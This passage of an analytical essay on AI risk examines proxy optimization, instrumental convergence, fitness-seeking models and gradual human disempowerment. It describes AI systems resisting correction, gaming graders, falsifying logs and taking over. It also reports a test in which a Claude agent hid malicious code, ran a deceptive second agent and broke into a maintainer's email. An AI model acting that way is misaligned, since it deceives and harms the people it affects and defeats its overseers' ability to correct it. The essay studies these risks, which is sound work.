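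The first answer to the objection is that a strong enough proxy optimizer would seek influence without any separate flaw. Planners with very different goals share some intermediate aims, an idea called instrumental convergence. A system designed to lower crime figures and one designed to raise profits can both do better with more resources, and neither can continue its task if someone switches it off or assigns it a different one.

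The last of Clarke's five mechanisms is opposition to people taking back influence, which can take two forms. In the mild form, an extension of ambiguity, AI becomes better and better at keeping the figures good, and people see no reason to intervene. In the stronger form, AI systems actively oppose changes because a change would lower their scores. In his summary of Clarke's post, Rohin Shah named dependence and opposition as his own main reasons for expecting lock-in.

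The form that opposition takes depends on how general the AI is. Clarke imagines a police service that tries to minimize complaints before the end of each day. It might give better protection to people who don't file complaints, since that works within hours. It wouldn't run an advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, because the results would come too late. A more general system could split a protest movement by drawing its attention to other issues, cut the funding for research on AI that pursues harder-to-measure goals, or undermine the movement's leaders.

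A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the time horizon matters so much. Suppose a policing system can prevent the city from changing its objective by running a campaign today. The campaign costs 30 points of today's score. Without it, the change would cost 1 point a day from tomorrow onward. A system that counts only today's score loses 30 points by running the campaign, while one that also counts the next 365 days gains 335. Many training methods instead discount the future, counting each step at a fraction γ of the one before. The campaign is then worthwhile if:

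γ/(1 − γ) > 30

This holds when γ is above about 0.968. The two systems could have the same proxy and be equally clever, but only the one that looks further ahead would have a reason to resist.

Christiano's talk describes how a system that cares only about its score could end up taking over. It could flatter its raters, write code that breaks their tests, falsify the logs, or compromise the server so that nobody can find out later what happened. Each of these fails if people eventually discover it and lower the score. The only way to rule out that failure is to take away people's power to change the score. Christiano didn't expect systems to work steadily up this list, because people would catch and punish the steps in the middle. He didn't know whether a system that understood this would learn to behave well or learn to avoid only the misbehavior that people can catch.

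Instrumental convergence is a claim about what would help a system, so it doesn't establish what any system will do. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that lists power-seeking as a separate premise from the difficulty of building aligned AI. That separation seems right, because a system also has to plan, understand that people might correct it, and have a good enough chance of getting away with resistance. For the campaign in the example, a small chance that the city would notice and scrap the system could easily outweigh 335 points.

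Still, AI agents have already treated people as obstacles. Field reports an example that Christiano gave in Toronto, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, but a human maintainer could block it. The agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to argue for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email. The case shows that manipulating people can be a useful step even in a short task. It doesn't quite show resistance to correction, because the maintainer wasn't one of the agent's overseers.

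Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Clarke's post, expects strong pressure against building short-horizon systems, even though they might seem the obvious choice. Her reason is that long-term planning in the open-ended real world brings large returns to anyone who wants economic, political or military gains. The organizations that deploy such planners benefit before the danger to everyone appears.

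Once a system resists its overseers on purpose, the failure is adversarial by the definition used here, even if its only goal is a low complaint count. A habit that weakens correction without that purpose need not be adversarial. If training rewards the police service for looking after people who don't complain, the city will receive fewer complaints without anyone having planned it. But a fixed habit works only against the kind of correction that was in use when it developed, and the city could switch to an anonymous survey. A system would almost certainly have to plan to keep defeating each new method people try.

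### High scores without a long-term plan

Some systems could fall between a simple proxy optimizer and a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines a "fitness-seeker" as an AI that pursues success in training, or something very close to it, for its own sake. One reason to expect fitness-seekers is that they are simpler than schemers. A schemer must also reason that a high score will serve a later purpose. If that reasoning never changes what the system does in training, it may disappear, leaving only the pursuit of the score.

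Redwood Research distinguishes several kinds, including these:

| Kind | What it pursues |
|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | A high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | A high total of later, discounted rewards credited to the single action it is taking |
| Deployment influence-seeker | Being the system that developers select and put to work, even at the cost of reward |

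The danger from a reward-seeker depends on how long a period it treats as one episode. If a policing system gets its reward at the end of each shift, it has no time to disempower anyone. If it treats a ten-year contract with the city as one episode, a takeover could be the surest way to a high reward. Google DeepMind's approval-based training method could help by producing systems that seek reward for only one action at a time, since taking over the world in a single action would be nearly impossible. Redwood Research is not very reassured by this, because a system might still coordinate its actions. If some of them gave it control of the rewards, it could then reward the others with almost no sacrifice.

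Developers will probably notice reward-seekers. One way to detect them is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it, though it might not believe the offer. Redwood Research sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models.

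Developers who notice the problem may make it worse. If they keep training until the tests stop finding reward-seekers, they may get a system that aims to survive selection, which would turn down the reward to avoid exposure. Developers then have to deploy a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or lose the race to a competitor. Christiano raised the same worry in his talk, saying that if developers punish every small act of misbehavior they can detect, a system may learn that misbehavior is worthwhile only on a large scale.

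This is Goodhart's law applied to alignment tests, and it is the most direct way for the proxy story to lead to influence-seeking. Developers optimize a measure of good behavior until it selects for systems that protect themselves, though nobody set out to build a power-seeking AI. However, Redwood Research is describing idealized types and expects real systems to have mixed motives. It also says that avoiding this outcome wouldn't be exceptionally hard without a race, so the outcome depends partly on competition.

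Fitness-seekers also show that an AI can be deceptive without seeking influence. A reward-seeker that deliberately fools its grader during one task is already adversarial, but its goals don't extend past the task. It can do harm without making the harm last. Redwood Research suspects that such a system wouldn't stay focused on the short term. If it has even slight long-term goals, those may come to dominate once it reflects on what it wants, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to make sure it still wants reward later.

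### Systems that last because others don't

A second answer is that competition could keep bad systems in place even if no system tries to stay. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim when they predict that decision-makers who resist replacing people will lose out to those who don't. Part II also allows for this, since Christiano says his concern is the same whether the trial and error happens inside one computer or among engineers who keep adjusting an automated company.

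Suppose 10 percent of the policing systems in use store their records in a format that no rival can read. Switching away from these systems is difficult, so cities replace only 5 percent of them each year, compared with 20 percent of the rest. If cities choose replacements at random from the original mix, the share of systems with unreadable formats rises to about 31 percent and stays there. If cities copy whatever other cities are using, it passes 90 percent after about 30 years. This happens without any system planning it, and the companies that sell the systems need not have planned it either.

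That is clearly non-adversarial, but it isn't permanent. Each awkward system lasts only 20 years on average, and a law requiring a common format would end the problem. The incompatible format does nothing to stop such a law. For selection to defeat a determined reform, it would have to favor systems that respond to reforms, and then systems that anticipate them. A system that anticipates reforms in order to survive them is an influence-seeker, and competition could produce one without anybody wanting it. So this answer either describes a problem that isn't permanent or leads more slowly to the influence-seeking systems in Part II.

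Competition between countries might also prevent correction. Every AI system could accept correction while every country was afraid to correct its own systems first. This is the strongest case for a catastrophe in which no AI resists correction, but the obstacle lasts only as long as the rivals fail to agree to correct their systems together.

### People who defend the proxy

The third answer is that people would do the resisting. New York's police department resisted scrutiny of its crime figures for years without help from AI. People can keep resisting for a long time if each generation inherits the same interests. Clarke observes that for 150 years Māori values have been only one of many influences on New Zealand's future.

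In New Zealand, however, the settlers were getting what they wanted. If the people defending a proxy benefit from it, then it serves their goals but not everyone else's, and the result is closer to an oligarchy than to a society that has lost control of its machines. If they don't benefit, they have reason to stop defending it. People could still sincerely defend a proxy that harmed them, like the misled investors in Part I, but they and everyone who could correct them would have to stay deceived for generations. People might also knowingly give up control to win a contest, as one side does in the model of two rival teams.

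The AI in these cases can be entirely obedient, so the failure is still non-adversarial in the sense used here. Human ambition or error takes the place of AI influence-seeking, but the resulting arrangement is hard to sustain. The surest way to make it last is to instruct AI to protect it from anyone who later tries to change it. An AI that followed this instruction out of loyalty to the people who gave it would resist everyone who came after them. It would then be seeking influence in the ordinary sense, although on human instructions.

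## Whether the lasting result would be an existential catastrophe

Suppose people lose control for good, whatever it is that keeps them from regaining it. The sixth premise says the result would be bad enough to count as existential. Part I of *What failure looks like* gives little idea of how bad it would be, and Clarke lists four quite different worlds that would fit the story:

- People become so much weaker than AI that they slowly die out, as some insect species are doing now.
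- AI cures disease and aging, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world, and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
- Life is better than today, but human values are only one influence on the future, and people get to use just 1 percent of the resources that a civilization from Earth could ever reach.
- Life is much better than today, because people kept correcting the proxies until they captured much of what people value. Even so, people don't use everything they could have.

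Clarke thinks Christiano had the 1 percent world in mind, but doesn't see why it would be the most likely. The much better world fits oddly in the list because it assumes that correction mostly worked.

### Where the verdict depends on the definition

Human extinction seems the clearest case, but there is an exception. Greaves argues that if existential catastrophe means extinction, it should mean the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. AI that replaced people need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if it could think and feel as they do, or if it created large numbers of other beings with good lives. This exception probably wouldn't apply here, because nothing about a system that maximizes production or minimizes crime figures suggests it would do either.

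The 1 percent world is harder to judge. On the expected-value definition, it counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, so the verdict depends on how good the future was expected to be. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, immediate extinction is worth 0, and value rises in proportion to resources, so the 1 percent world is worth 1. If the future had an expected value of 40 before AI took over, people have lost 97.5 percent of it. If they were likely to ruin the future anyway and its expected value was only 2, they have lost half, which is a borderline case.

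Many writers instead define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. If potential means the best future still possible, the 1 percent world loses 99 percent of it, whatever people expected before. Greaves rejects this reading because of cases like a global dictatorship that people have a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. The best future is still possible, so under this reading no potential is lost, yet nearly all the expected value is. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

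| Permanent end state | Premature extinction | Most expected value lost | Best possible future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die out | Yes, unless worthy successors remain | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception |
| Long lives in virtual realities | No | Probably | Yes |
| Better lives, 1 percent of resources | No | Depends on earlier prospects | Yes |
| Much better lives, some resources unused | No | Probably not | Depends on how much goes unused |

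These verdicts also depend on population ethics. One percent of the resources within reach would still be far more than everyone alive today could use, so losing the other 99 percent matters so much only if it is very important to create additional happy people. Greaves notes that extinction is naturally a vast loss on a theory that adds up everyone's welfare, but that it is less clear what follows from theories concerned with how events affect particular people. Those theories would give even less reason to object to the 1 percent world than to extinction, because the people in that world are better off than people are now.

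The definitions refer to events, and a gradual loss of control may not contain one. Greaves considers a definition that compares humanity's prospects at two dates, which handles slow decline well. If those prospects worsened by 5 percent a year, no single year would look like an existential catastrophe, but 90 percent of the expected value would be gone after 45 years.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

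Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that roughly divide Clarke's list. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. The economy grows quickly, and almost all of it eventually serves AI operations, such as calculations that no person understands or needs. Crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, but nobody could mount an effective protest. Human culture might flourish while becoming marginal. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists produce remarkable work with modern tools inside states that other people run.

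Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs, or lose their basic freedom, in a world that looks wealthy. Food and housing become unaffordable while entertainment and pleasant drugs stay cheap. This could lead to something like Clarke's virtual realities. Laws become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI, and governments treat human decisions as a security risk.

Absolute disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe on most views if it were permanent. Relative disempowerment is much closer to the 1 percent world. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, but that judgment depends on unused resources mattering a great deal. A reader who doesn't share that judgment could accept their account of how people lose influence and still deny that the result is an existential catastrophe.

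One reply is that relative disempowerment wouldn't stay comfortable. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes a similar distinction between "disenfranchisement", where humanity no longer shapes civilization, and "incapacitation", where people can't build good lives for themselves. Bales argues that disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely because people who want humanity to survive currently make many important decisions. That is a good reason to worry, but losing this safeguard is harmful only if something happens that it would have stopped. Bales also finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and considers the case for expecting such AI speculative.

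### How people could die out without anyone intending it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that extinction needs a separate argument. People live in scattered places and varied conditions, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to supply such an argument in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, with a story in which nobody sets out to kill humanity.

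In the story, robots win legal rights, join the workforce in 2030 and soon do nearly all paid work. They become most of the world's customers and voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure pays better than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people rises in some places because it doesn't harm machines. People protest but have no economic or political power. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining people have starved.

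If a field would earn $1,000 a year from wheat and $10,000 from solar panels that power a data center, its owner will choose the panels unless hungry people can outbid the data center. They can't if they have lost their wages and own nothing. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets may stop maintaining the supply chains people need. For example, a fertilizer plant that loses most of its customers might close even though the remaining farmers still want to buy from it.

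However, the owner of that field now has $10,000 a year and can buy food elsewhere. For everyone to starve, owners would also have to lose their property, or food would have to be unavailable at any price. Critch and Tsimerman address this by making robots the owners and voters, but that takes a long series of decisions that people could refuse to make. The ending of their story is also adversarial and not entirely unintentional, because some people try to regain control by force and the machines kill them "as pests".

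In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of those cases. This is a personal estimate, not the output of a model, and because it includes armed conflict, it can't serve as an estimate of the risk from proxy failure alone.

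### What it costs to keep people alive

Greenblatt doubts such endings mainly because keeping people alive is cheap. He estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 percent of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1 percent is about 40 cents a day for each person. At a wholesale price of $250 a tonne, that buys 1.6 kilograms of wheat, which has more than twice the calories a person needs. His estimate is therefore reasonable for survival rations but too low for the diets people eat now, since farming alone makes up about 4 percent of world output. Both percentages would shrink if AI made the economy much larger and food prices stayed the same.

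A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that individual companies make this choice, not civilization as a whole, and that they face competition. Suppose one company spends $10,000 a month, half on one human worker and half on five AI workers, while its rival spends the same amount on ten AI workers. The rival gets more done for the same money, attracts investors, cuts its prices and eventually drives the first company out of business.

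This is a strong argument that companies won't keep people on the payroll. But people can live on investments or public support without being employed, and a tax that every company pays gives no company an advantage over the others.

The defender then extended the argument to countries, comparing one that supports its people with a rival that spends everything on power. The outcome depends on whether the share of output spent on support shrinks. Suppose support costs 1 percent of output at first, the economy grows 10 percent a year, and the cost of food stays fixed. If the generous country falls behind each year by whatever share it spends, its annual losses are 1 percent, 0.91 percent, 0.83 percent and so on. The gap levels off with the generous country about 10 percent smaller than its rival, which most countries could survive.

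Food may not stay cheap, though, because the land used to grow it has other uses. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels averaging 10 watts per square meter would supply 20 kilowatts from that much land, enough to run ten AI chips that each draw 2 kilowatts, including cooling. The chips might well be worth more to a company than the food. Other land would be plentiful at first, since crops cover only about 12 percent of the world's ice-free land and deserts are better for solar power. But if machine infrastructure covered 1 percent of ice-free land and doubled every three years, it would fill everything except the cropland in about 19 years.

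Sustaining people would take few resources, as long as someone with enough power wanted to do it and could keep some land from going to the highest bidder. The share of resources required would have to become very large before it deterred an owner who cared about people even slightly, but if nobody in control cared at all, even 1 percent would be too much.

### Goals that leave no room for people

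Donald Hobson, who commented on Clarke's post, expects that indifference. He argues that most easily measured goals, if AI pursues them hard enough, lead to a universe with no people in it. For law enforcement, he sees no sharp line between running education programs, reducing lead pollution and using nanotechnology to rewire human brains so that everyone obeys the law. A system rewarded for accurate weather forecasts would freeze the Earth solid, because a frozen planet is predictable. One rewarded for reducing cancer could succeed by eliminating everyone who might get it.

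Hobson also doesn't expect many such systems to balance one another. He thinks that if they fight, people will die in the crossfire, and if they cooperate, they will divide the universe among their strange goals. In his view, humans will continue to survive only if some AI is aiming for that, because human survival is such a specific state of the world.

This extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes to its physical limit, with human life as one of those attributes. It assumes AI far more capable than people, with control over matter at the molecular scale and enough power that people can neither threaten it nor offer it anything. It also assumes that the AI's goals have no limits. A policing system whose goal covers only one city's complaints until midnight gains nothing by rearranging the solar system, and Bales similarly expects systems with narrow goals to have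 little reason to seize all of civilization.

Hobson's conclusion doesn't follow if AI is weaker than he assumes. A company that can't yet build a robot workforce needs customers and technicians, however crude its objective is. Hobson later added that he was describing the final state, and that people might still be around for decades while things went wrong in the way Christiano described. That concession matters because people could still change the goals during those decades. Once systems with the abilities he assumes prevent them from doing so, the failure becomes adversarial.

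### A weakened society and a sudden shock

Proxy failures could also contribute to an existential catastrophe without directly causing it. Clarke gives the example, in a footnote, of a health-advice algorithm that minimizes short-term deaths. During a pandemic it might recommend a complete lockdown, which saves lives this month but does more harm later by damaging mental health and the economy. A society that had followed such advice for years could be less able to cope with the next disaster.

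Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the fullest account of this indirect route. She contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which an event such as a superintelligence seizing power causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the latter, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate.

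Her main illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communications start making worse mistakes, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

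Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from the pandemic, and interconnection helped, since countries shared research and vaccines. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, recovery would only have to preserve enough for a worthwhile future, not restore today's institutions or technologies. Survivors might have thousands of years to rebuild.

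The objection to one-sided feedback loops in *Why do we need social singularity?* also applies to Kasirzadeh's account. In her "perfect storm" scenario, people protest and riot, but their reactions never fix anything. She acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to recognize the point at which a society can no longer contain its problems, and proposes studying it with computer simulations.

### Whether proxy optimization would be the cause

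Much of the perfect storm scenario has little to do with proxies. Somebody plans the cyberattack, criminals break into household devices, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and governments choose to spy on their citizens. Recommenders that manipulate people and trading systems that amplify one another's errors are closer to proxy failure, but they are only part of the scenario. It supports the claim that AI harms can combine much more than the claim that optimizing proxies could cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

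Proxy failure could still account for much of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a terrible war or pandemic has a 10 percent chance of happening this century. A healthy society would have a 1 percent chance of never recovering from it, and a society whose measures have stopped working would have a 5 percent chance. Proxy failure would then raise the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Four out of five of those catastrophes would not have happened in the healthy society, though all of them also depend on the war or pandemic occurring.

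The scenario does not need the outside shock. Suppose the agent that loosens a power grid's safety thresholds to reduce outages causes a blackout across a continent, and hospitals have few emergency supplies because their software had been optimizing reported readiness. Millions of people could die, and every cause would be a proxy failure, since nobody attacked anything and no system was hiding from its overseers.

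Even this disaster would probably not be existential, partly because a long blackout would also shut down the data centers. Survivors would lose the help of AI, but the systems that had been misleading them would also stop, and people could go back to counting supplies by hand. Permanent disempowerment depends on the machine economy continuing to run, whereas a collapse, to be existential, would have to last even after much of that economy had stopped. That would probably take something more lasting than a failed proxy, such as a pathogen that kept spreading or a war that ruined the climate.
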